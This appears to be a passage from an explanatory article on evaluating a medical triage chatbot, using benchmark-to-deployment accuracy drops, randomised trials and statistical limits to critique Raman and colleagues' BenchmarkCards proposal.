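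In the third step, the service measures how far the score drops. The chatbot gets 84 per cent right from single messages in patients' own words, and 74 per cent over whole conversations. The service had decided to accept a drop of at most five points from the original 90. It changes the chatbot to always ask when the symptoms began and how severe they are. In a test on new patients, the chatbot then gets 87 per cent right.

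In the fourth step, the service ranks the assumptions it cannot settle through conversations. It may find good published evidence that patients who reach the right service recover sooner. Whether patients will follow the chatbot's advice is much less certain, so this is the assumption to test.

The fifth step is a trial in which the service randomly assigns people who contact its advice line to the chatbot or to a nurse, as before, and records where they go. If only 65 per cent of the chatbot's users go to the right place, the 87 per cent was a poor forecast. The service can use the lower figure, or change the product so that more people follow its advice. Raman and colleagues suggest a reminder system, and the chatbot could also book the appointment.

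A small remaining drop in performance between the benchmark and real use is not enough to make a system safe to deploy, contrary to what Raman and colleagues say. A chatbot that is right half the time both on the benchmark and in use has no drop. The service also has to set a minimum standard and compare the chatbot with what it would replace. If 72 per cent of the people who spoke to a nurse went to the right place, the chatbot would make the service worse, even if the benchmark had predicted its performance perfectly.

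These steps also do little to rule out rare harms. If none of 400 conversations contains dangerous advice, the upper bound on its rate is still 3/400, or about one in 130. The service would need to test for such failures with hard prompts before the trial and monitor for them afterwards.

### What researchers have not yet shown

Raman and colleagues describe BenchmarkCards as "proposed but not validated". They have worked out the contributions of different assumptions for only one trial. They also admit that some assumptions do not fit neatly into their two types, and that some outcomes take too long to measure directly.

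The method's proponents answer the objection that it costs too much by saying that testers need only a few samples from the setting of use to check the assumptions about conversations. A few samples can reveal a large drop in accuracy but cannot rule one out. With 50 conversations and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. A service that tests too few conversations could therefore miss a drop and treat the assumption as verified.

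Testing only the code the AI wrote would not have shown that using AI slowed down the developers in METR's 2025 trial. Raman and colleagues are therefore too generous in accepting benchmarks as representative in fields such as coding, where testers can run a program in isolation.

Research on similar tools gives some reason for doubt. Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools for responsible AI development, including documentation forms. Most of the evaluations examined whether people found a tool usable, largely in small laboratory studies, rather than whether it changed how AI is developed. Berman and colleagues also cite research showing that companies can use impact assessments to their own advantage. Researchers could test BenchmarkCards more directly by giving some hospital purchasing teams a benchmark score and others the same score with a completed card.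 Both groups would forecast how well the product will work with patients, and a trial would show whose forecasts were more accurate.
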